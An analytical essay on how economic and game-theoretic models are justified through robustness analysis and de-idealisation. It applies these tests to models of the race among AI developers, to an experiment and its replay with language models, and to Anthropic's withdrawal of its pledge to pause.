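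Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also offer a counterexample from auction theory. The result that different auction rules earn the seller the same revenue holds under many changes to the model's assumptions, but it fails when bidders' valuations depend on one another. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that robustness analysis is supposed to reveal such failures. This is a good reply, but it works only if someone has varied the assumption that matters.

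Some defenders of robustness analysis partly accept the worry that the variants of a model all share a framework, and this seems to be the most serious objection for rational-choice models. A modeller could vary the transport costs in Krugman's model, or the order of moves in a game about Genoa, many times without learning whether people play equilibrium strategies.

Odenbaugh later put his objection as a dilemma in *Robustness Redux*. If the replacement assumption is true, we don't need robustness, and if it is another idealisation, the worry remains. *Idealizations and Partitions* defends robustness for cases where the idealisations together cover all the possibilities. For example, bidders in an auction may dislike risk, enjoy it or be indifferent to it. If it follows in all three cases that they bid less than the item is worth to them, we can rely on that result without knowing which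 case applies.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen proposes that a new derivation should make us more confident that the common core is needed for the result, and less confident that any assumption the derivation omits is needed. Margherita Harris had objected to the 2010 independence condition, arguing that if a result follows from the core and one extra assumption, we should already expect it to follow from the core and another. Lehtinen thinks her objection is cogent only if one accepts his rule. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of a different defence, Jonah Schupbach's, in which robustness eliminates rival explanations.

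McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that a derivation is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. Lehtinen answers that modellers often don't know what follows from their assumptions until they work it out. He agrees that the support a derivation provides is not empirical, and that it is negligible if everyone already thought the discarded assumption was irrelevant.

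Lehtinen's position on robustness seems right. In the earlier example, finding the distinctive implication raised the model's probability from 0.3 to 0.77, because the implication had a probability of 0.8 under the model and 0.1 under the rival. Suppose there is an even chance that the implication comes from a tractability assumption, in which case its probability under the model is also only 0.1. Its overall probability under the model is then 0.45, and finding it raises the model's probability only to 0.66. A robustness analysis that removed this doubt would restore the 0.77. But if nobody looks for the implication in the world, the model's probability stays at 0.3, however many times economists derive the implication.

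### De-idealising a model, with or without mathematics

Robustness analysis usually replaces one false assumption with another, while de-idealisation aims for a truer one. Quack discusses Peruzzi and Cevolani's strict definition of de-idealisation, which requires the new model to have the same target as the old one, drop one of its idealisations and contain it as a special case. A version of Haywood's convoy game in which the storm can last for any length of time could meet this definition, since his one-day storm would be a special case.

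Such neat examples are uncommon. As Reiss and others have pointed out, the parts of a model depend on one another, so changing one assumption often means changing others. The designers of the spectrum auctions couldn't solve the more realistic versions of their models. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan therefore describe de-idealisation as several activities, which include reformulating a model and situating it in a particular context. How much de-idealisation a model needs depends on its intended use.

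Quack would de-idealise models with narratives, which differ from chronicles because they connect events as well as ordering them. Germany's 1917 decision shows what a narrative might add. Goemans and Fey's argument is about leaders who need a decisive victory, but the German leadership was divided. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, resisted the submarine campaign until the military leaders won over the Kaiser. A historian who describes this replaces a simplified leader with several real people, without solving a new game.

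The model's result no longer applies to this more realistic account, so the historian would have to show that the men who prevailed were those who thought they needed a decisive victory, and that they pressed for the campaign for that reason.

### Questions to ask of any model

1. What exactly is the model supposed to explain, and what causal hypothesis does it suggest about that event or pattern?
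2. What is the most credible rival explanation, and how likely was the outcome if the rival is true?
3. Which assumptions or parameter values did the modeller choose because they gave the right outcome?
4. What independent evidence is there of the players' options, payoffs and beliefs?
5. What else should we find if the hypothesis is true that we would probably not find if the rival is true? Has anyone looked?
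6. Which change in conditions should alter behaviour, and did behaviour change when that condition did?
7. Do the records show the steps by which the cause is supposed to have produced the outcome?
8. Does the study measure the same effect that the model describes, including what people learn from one another's actions?
9. Does the result survive different or more realistic idealisations, and which doubtful assumptions has nobody replaced?
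10. Has the model, with its parameters already fixed, correctly predicted a case that its author had not seen?

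## What do models of the race among AI developers assume and derive?

Nobody knows how the competition to build advanced AI will end, so a modeller can't tailor the assumptions to the outcome, as Greif and Zagare could when they modelled episodes whose endings they knew. Researchers have worked out what developers would do under various assumptions about profit, danger and rivalry. They mostly use race models, which are games where developers gain by finishing first and can speed up by spending more or by doing less on safety.

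### Capability, safety and enmity

The literature starts with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

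A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is 10, a team gains only one point by abandoning all precautions, while skill can add up to ten.

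If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s* in equilibrium, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by *s* × *e* × *d*/*µ*. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*). If this exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.

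If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take greater risks than stronger ones.

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. The second team could overtake a leader with safety *s* and a lead of *Δ* by choosing safety just below *s* − *Δ*. It would expect about *s* − *Δ* from its own AI, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) from the leader's. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at that level (or at 1, if *Δ*/*e* is higher). When the top two teams are level, the leader takes no precautions.

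With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 | 2 teams, *µ* = 10 | 5 teams, *µ* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the authors. A team that knows nothing has to plan for an average race, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. More teams usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak.

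Each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. The paper suggests that real teams might reach the equilibrium by cutting safety a little at a time in response to one another, but the model doesn't include that process.

### Three reasons to hurry, or to wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a rule that set the same pace for all of them. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for research that makes its AI more capable, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI can start at any lab and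 ruins all of them.

A lab's payoff is

*the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × a discount for the time until the lab arrives × (the value of its business + its chance of winning the prize × the prize).*

Labs compete for commercial leadership. This competition and discounting both give a lab a reason to arrive sooner. The shared risk of catastrophe gives it a reason to wait, but the lab considers only its own losses in a catastrophe, not its rivals'.

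Gan needs five symbols to state how the three combine:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the discount rate per month.
- *κ* is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. When *κ* is 0.075, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start by about 2.5.
- *π* is the prize as a share of the industry's total value, which also includes each lab's business.
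- *V* is the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard falls if all labs take one month longer.

Total hazard is the sum of the monthly risks over the takeoff. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. If *V* is 8.3% a month, an extra month lowers the total to about 1.30 and the probability to about 73%. A month's delay gives safety researchers time to learn things that make every later system less dangerous, but it also exposes the world to the existing systems for longer. At the pace Gan assumes for racing labs, the extra knowledge takes away 10.8% of the total hazard and the extra exposure adds back 2.6%.

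Suppose there are three labs, with *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. A lab that arrives a month earlier than planned gains 0.25% from the shorter wait. It also raises its chance of winning from one third by about 1.7 percentage points. With these numbers the prize is worth three times a lab's own business, so the better odds add 2.5% to what the lab expects to have, for a total gain of 2.75%.

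If that lab instead delays on its own, the hazard falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two are as dangerous as before. It therefore accepts another month only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75%. In general, labs in an equilibrium where all choose the same share stop slowing down where

*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,*

which here is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

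A shared rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff has a much lower hurdle. All labs delay together, so the hazard drops by the whole of *V* and no lab falls behind. The rule therefore slows them until *V* = *r*, which is 0.25% a month. In Gan's main scenario, *V* rises with the research share, so a higher hurdle means faster development.

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
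| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real labs or catastrophes. The common rule nearly stops capability research, yet the takeoff still ends within six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months however slowly the labs develop. After 69 months there is almost 3,000 times as much compute, so 0.06% of it is more than the labs had in total at the start. Labs whose models barely improve for years might not be able to pay for that growth.

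If one lab adopts the 0.06% share by itself, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. That follows almost directly from the payoff, since audits don't change what a lab gains by arriving early. Even if audits raised every lab's safety share to 25%, the labs would increase their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 54%.

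### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan set the values in the row for racing labs beforehand, so only the other rows are results. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the research share at 50% and chose *κ* so that racing labs would pick that share.

| Status | Inputs |
| --- | --- |
| Judgements from the AI Futures Project's example | Three labs; an 18-month takeoff at full speed; a 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed; 40% if a regulator caps each company's risk |
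| Assumed or imposed by Gan | 50% of compute for capability research and 5% for safety; compute doubling every six months; AI at the end of the takeoff making research ten times as fast; a prize worth half the industry's value; a discount rate of 0.25% a month |
| Fitted to these numbers | The contest sensitivity *κ*; how quickly safety research reduces danger; the scale of the hazard; the speed of research |
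| Measured from labs' behaviour or from past accidents | None |

At a 50% research share, the hazard side of the model gives *V* = 8.3%. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75%, and Gan chooses *κ* so that the contest accounts for the remaining 7.5%. If Gan had imposed a 25% research share, *κ* would have been 0.061, and for a 75% share it would have been 0.082. Labs in the model would have chosen those shares just as exactly. Matching the 50% share therefore supports the model no more than a 60% turnout supports a voting model with an adjustable payoff for duty.

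The fit determines only the product of *κ* and *π*, not *κ* itself. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, *κ* would have to be 0.15, and a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds by six.

Gan does show that if the danger is as great as the scenario assumes, and labs know it but still put half their compute into capability research, then impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses can't be their only reasons. Gan names the contest as the other reason, but the labs' beliefs could also explain their choice. *V* is proportional to the total hazard, so a lab that thinks the danger is small sees less value in waiting. By Gan's figures, labs that put the probability of catastrophe at full speed at about 12% would put half their compute into capability research even with no contest, and at 10%, they would put in more.

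The same research share is therefore consistent with either a fierce contest among labs that expect disaster or no contest among labs that mostly don't. Austria's attack on Serbia in 1914 was ambiguous in the same way. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of disaster of 5% to 10%, and reasonably argues that the probability should be higher if takeoff happens at full speed. But a lab's decision depends on what its own leaders believe, and the model has no data on that.

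In Gan's results, the importance of the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each lab must first take into account the full hazard its research adds, including losses to others, labs use 3.1% of compute for research and the probability of catastrophe is 33%. Removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every private gain from speed three times as much relative weight. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular part of the race to the contest.

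Some versions of the scenario have no solution of the kind Gan wants. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes labs choose 50%. And if safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, *V* would be negative at every research share, because the delay would only prolong the exposure. Labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. So the model's case for slowing down depends on how fast safety research reduces danger, which Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's guess of 40%.

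### Does another lab make the others hurry?

Gan's formula seems to imply that it does, since both *Nr* and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* grow with the number of labs. The prize's share *π* shrinks as labs join, but more slowly than *N* − 1 grows. But the formula relies on a convention about danger. Gan first assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of four labs is less dangerous than each of three. Gan also tries the alternative, in which every lab is as dangerous as one of the original three, so a fourth lab adds a third to the total.

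The two conventions give these hurdles for *V*, in percent a month:

| Labs | Industry's hazard fixed | Each lab's hazard fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

If the industry's hazard is fixed, labs put 11% of compute into research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three and the maximum of 95% when there are four. If each lab's hazard is fixed instead, a fourth lab makes the others slow down slightly. This is because an extra competitor doesn't reduce the share of the danger that each lab causes and therefore takes into account, while the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab expects to have.

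In Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs, adding a lab never lowers the probability of catastrophe. If each lab's hazard is fixed, the probability rises with every added lab. If the industry's hazard is fixed, it rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four, but a fifth lab makes no difference because the others are already at the maximum research share. Someone who wants to explain why a particular lab sped up after a rival appeared would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth. That depends on whether a new lab adds a separate chance of disaster, which is a question about the technology, not about incentives.

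### Firms that can watch each other

Labs in Gan's model choose one pace for the whole takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees what the other has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits.

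In one example, safety advances at half of top speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does. If both firms race instead of keeping to that threshold, they develop twice as fast, and each firm's profit grows faster by half of 2 − 1, or 0.5. If the risk of disaster from racing is below 0.5 in the same units, both firms prefer racing and can't sustain a slower pace.

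A leader who slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 2, which is 1. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off keeping to the threshold together, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. Racing and restraint are therefore both equilibria in this range. In one such case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a firm slightly ahead gets 0.340 by slowing down until its rival catches up and 0.345 by racing on. If the risk is above 1, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never does, so restraint is the only equilibrium.

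In the middle range, profits, technology and danger are the same in both equilibria, and only the firms' expectations of each other differ. If two firms in this range race, their incentives alone don't explain why. One would also need evidence that each expected the other to keep going.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can develop a system internally for some months before its rival sees it can build a lead that the rival's late response won't erase. Unless the danger is so great that restraint always holds, the firms can't keep to the threshold if this delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the lab.

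Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh had found that openness can also do harm. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing AI, not from having it. If firms see each other stop immediately, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

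In that model, each firm also has some doubt about whether its rival is rational or would race regardless. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can remove an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. Proof that the rival has stopped would arrive sooner, so each firm prefers to wait for it and stop second. Even faster detection restores the equilibrium.

### Fixed resources and imitation

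*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

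In the model, reaching AGI is worth having on average when there are fewer than a critical number of firms. With more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at the same critical number, and the extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms.

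Competition can also slow developers down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci 2026) examines when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of being first can make them release it too early. But a firm may also wait, letting its rivals run the risks and learning from their experience, and then too few firms enter the market.

The models above assume that developers calculate their best replies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that developers copy whoever does well. In its simulations, 100 developers race in pairs. A careful developer works at normal speed, and a reckless one works 1.5 times as fast but loses everything with probability *p*. A third type starts careful, then copies its opponent's last move. When the final prize is close and much larger than any profit along the way, two careful developers share it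 equally, two reckless ones also share it but finish sooner, and a reckless developer racing a careful one takes it all.

If everyone is reckless, developers earn 1.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time as if everyone is careful, so they earn more by all being reckless when *p* is below one third. But a developer who is equally likely to meet either type earns 4.5 × (1 − *p*) times as much by being reckless, so carefulness spreads only if *p* is above about 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers become reckless even though they would all be better off careful. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it grows when more than two teams compete in each race.

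If the prize is far off, caution tends to spread by itself, sometimes even where developers would earn more by taking risks. The paper recommends encouraging risk-taking where it would earn more, and warns that regulation would do harm when *p* is below one third. However, it measures welfare by developers' earnings, which leaves out effects on anyone outside the race, even in the version where one developer's disaster also hurts its competitors.

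Replacing calculation with imitation changes an idealisation that the other race models share. The dilemma still arises, so it doesn't depend on developers playing equilibrium strategies. But imitation doesn't describe AI labs well either, because developers in the simulations learn by copying whoever did well across many races with many participants. Three labs that race once can't learn that way, especially if the race ends in catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people play a repeated game with similar choices.

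### Where the models agree and where they reverse

| Conclusion | Models that imply it | Exceptions and reversals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can race although all would do better by holding back | Armstrong and colleagues; Gan; Fudenberg and Koh; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Han and colleagues | When danger is low, racing is best for the developers in Fudenberg and Koh and Han and colleagues |
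| More developers make the race more dangerous | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan, in most of the calculated cases; usually Armstrong and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot |
| More developers make each one hurry more | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan, up to four labs, if the industry's hazard is fixed | Gan, beyond three labs, if each lab's hazard is fixed |
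| Seeing rivals' progress makes the race safer | Fudenberg and Koh | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Developers can restrain themselves without a binding rule | Fudenberg and Koh, if the danger is great enough | Gan |
| Rivals slow down when one developer commits to caution | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan, if the prize is small compared with a lab's other business |
| Competition brings dangerous AI into use sooner | Most of the models | Choi and colleagues, if firms wait to learn from rivals |

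The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because every one of these models assumes that developers are rewarded for getting ahead and that speed is dangerous. One would expect a race from those assumptions, and deriving it five times doesn't show that AI labs face such rewards. The derivations are more informative in showing that the result holds with two firms or many, whether developers choose once or continuously, and whether they calculate their choices or imitate others.

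The models' conclusions usually reverse because of a single assumption. In Gan's model, labs can't sustain a voluntary slowdown because each sets its pace only once, so none can punish a lab that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and the fear of setting off a race can keep both from speeding up. Which model fits better depends on how quickly real labs can detect a rival's acceleration and change their own plans.

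In Gan's model, the effect of one lab's restraint on its rivals is even more sensitive to the assumed values. When a lab slows down a little, the others also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of a lab's business, and speed up if it is less. With three labs (*N* = 3), the threshold is a ratio of 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a slightly smaller prize would make the others speed up. Haywood's convoy game is at a similar threshold.

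The models also give different results when nobody is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are level take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety wins the race. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding at once are also level, but they slow to the pace of the common rule, because one lab's research advances them all equally and none can win by speeding up. Being level is therefore dangerous only when a lab can pull ahead by taking risks. Gan points out that actual open releases fall between these two cases, because labs publish late and keep some research private.

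Information about a rival has opposite effects in the models, depending on whether developers can adjust their choices later. Teams that choose once learn from a rival's capability only how close the race is, and a close race rewards risk. Firms that can keep adjusting also learn whether the other side is still holding back. An evaluator who published each lab's hidden progress would provide both kinds of information. If labs could slow down and speed up again within weeks, the report might help them restrain each other, but if they had already committed their compute for the year, the second-placed lab might learn only how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

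## Do race models explain how AI developers trade safety against speed?

Experiments can show whether people play a race game the way its equilibrium implies, but only evidence about AI developers can show whether they are in such a game.

### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. After the fifth round, and after every later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and a tie splits the prize. Each round also pays a few points:

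| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

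Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each on average. Two who always choose Unsafe would earn 68 each without setbacks, but the risk of a setback cuts this to 61, 27 or 7, depending on the maximum risk. When the maximum is 60% or 90%, both would therefore do better playing Safe. But against someone who always plays Safe, a player needs only one Unsafe move to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's average earnings from 59 to 99.

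A player can guard against this by copying the rival's last move. Domingos and Han looked for equilibria among four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. At 10% and 60%, both players choose Unsafe throughout in equilibrium. At 90%, both open with Safe and keep choosing it, because losing now earns more than drawing level. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never faces the setback and earns about 17 points, whereas drawing level would earn only 7.

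The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338 from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe moves in equilibrium | Unsafe moves by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 0% | 56% |

Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference, though it should have turned a reckless race into a safe one. Domingos and Han had announced this comparison before collecting any data. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but found no such relationship.

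The benchmark is also unreliable because it covers only four strategies. Suppose the maximum is 90% and a player stays Safe for four rounds, then plays Unsafe to the end. Against a rival who opens with Safe and then copies the player, this earns about 64 points on average, compared with 59 from staying Safe, so the safe outcome is no longer an equilibrium once players can use that plan. People clearly didn't play the four-strategy equilibrium, but we can't tell from the 56% how far they were from an equilibrium of the full game.

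Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after their original model had failed. A revised model predicted that behaviour would differ more at low risk, and people did play Unsafe more often in the added treatment. This is a modest success for a prediction made in advance, but 69% of the players in that treatment were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. The difference in play is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and who played whom.

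The revised model assumes that people copy strategies that earn more. It came close to the data only when the researchers made this copying almost random. With the best-fitting values, someone comparing two strategies that earn 59 and 27 points picks the better one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence for the model, and the fitted values suggest that payoffs explain only a small part of what people did.

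Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the study's title, that falling behind makes people reckless. It comes from unplanned analyses, and the effect depends on what happened in the previous round. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant. In a simpler regression that leaves out interactions between a player's position and the previous round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

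### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race with language models as players. Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent replication. Seven models played 30 two-player races each, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with the human records.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
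| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as in the four-strategy equilibrium. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also mostly played Safe at 60% risk, where the equilibrium is Unsafe. Two copies of the model that do this earn 59 points each, compared with 27 if both follow the equilibrium.

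The race models in the previous section mostly imply that more developers make a race more dangerous. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, but the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding players.

It is also unclear whether a language model's move is a response to the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven, about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the larger models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the original experiment,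 people's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how they played.

### What an experiment can't settle

The experimenters imposed every feature that makes the game a race. They set the prize, made the Unsafe choice faster and showed each player the rival's progress after every round. We can therefore learn from the results how people behave under these conditions, but not whether the conditions hold in the AI industry. The US government could make telecom companies bid under the rules that Plott had tested on students, but nobody can impose the rules of Domingos and Han's game on AI developers.

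An especially important difference is that the setback in this game hits only the winner, so a player can escape it by losing, whereas in Gan's model and that of Armstrong and colleagues, a catastrophe ruins everyone. The safe equilibrium at 90% exists because second place is safe. A developer who fears that a rival's AI will cause a disaster can't escape it by losing the race.

The experiment is more useful for suggesting the hypothesis that developers respond more to what a rival has just done than to the size of the danger. Even if they do, their reason may differ from the players'. The players knew the exact risk, so they learned nothing about it from a rival's Unsafe move. But when one AI company releases a powerful model and nothing terrible happens, others may conclude that such models are safer than they had thought.

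### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented decision about safety and speed is one by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants disagree about whether such promises were meant to hold even if other companies didn't pause.

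On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
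- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company would find the strictest safeguards very hard to achieve alone.

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

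The argument in Anthropic's policy sounds much like a race model, but its payoff differs from the one in Gan's model, where labs want a commercial prize. Anthropic says that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe. This is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity", where a team cares who wins. A developer with that motive might race even if winning brought no money.

The company's public reasons are also weak evidence of its actual ones. Suppose we start out thinking it 50% likely that rivals caused the decision. A company moved by rivals would say so nine times in ten. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for another reason might blame its rivals perhaps seven times in ten, because that sounds better than the alternatives. Hearing the company blame its rivals then raises the probability that they were the cause only from 50% to 56%.

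Two of the three stated reasons are not about rivals' speed, and the third is partly a technical problem that a company with no competitors would also face. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from the national security community.

Anthropic acknowledges that the feared situation "has not yet arisen", which means the company changed its policy in anticipation. We have no case of a leading developer pausing for a long time while its rivals kept going, so we have no evidence of how much it would lose.

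### Do the models' assumptions hold?

The remark about competitors blazing ahead suggests that executives believe there is a prize for being first. Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind think no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. But the race models' results depend on how much a head start is worth, which these beliefs don't establish. Data on customers could replace the value that Gan fitted. Being first may be worth a great deal if customers stay with whichever company reached a capability first, but it is worth little if they leave when a rival releases a better model and come back a few months later.

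Anthropic writes that the level of catastrophic risk, in which it includes threats to human existence, depends on what several developers do. This supports the models' assumption of a shared danger, though only for one company. The statement doesn't give the probability that Anthropic's leaders assign to disaster, and Gan's argument that labs must be competing for a prize depends on that probability. Anthropic's trouble with its own tests also shows that the models simplify a great deal by assuming developers know how dangerous each pace of development is.

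The record is mixed on whether AI developers adopt safeguards that slow them down. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says it did so alone and at reasonable cost. This is consistent with race models, in which even a racing developer takes precautions that slow it very little. Anthropic expects later safeguards to be much more expensive. If developers keep adopting cheap safeguards and abandon expensive ones, the trade-off is real, but any company with a limited budget could be expected to do the same.

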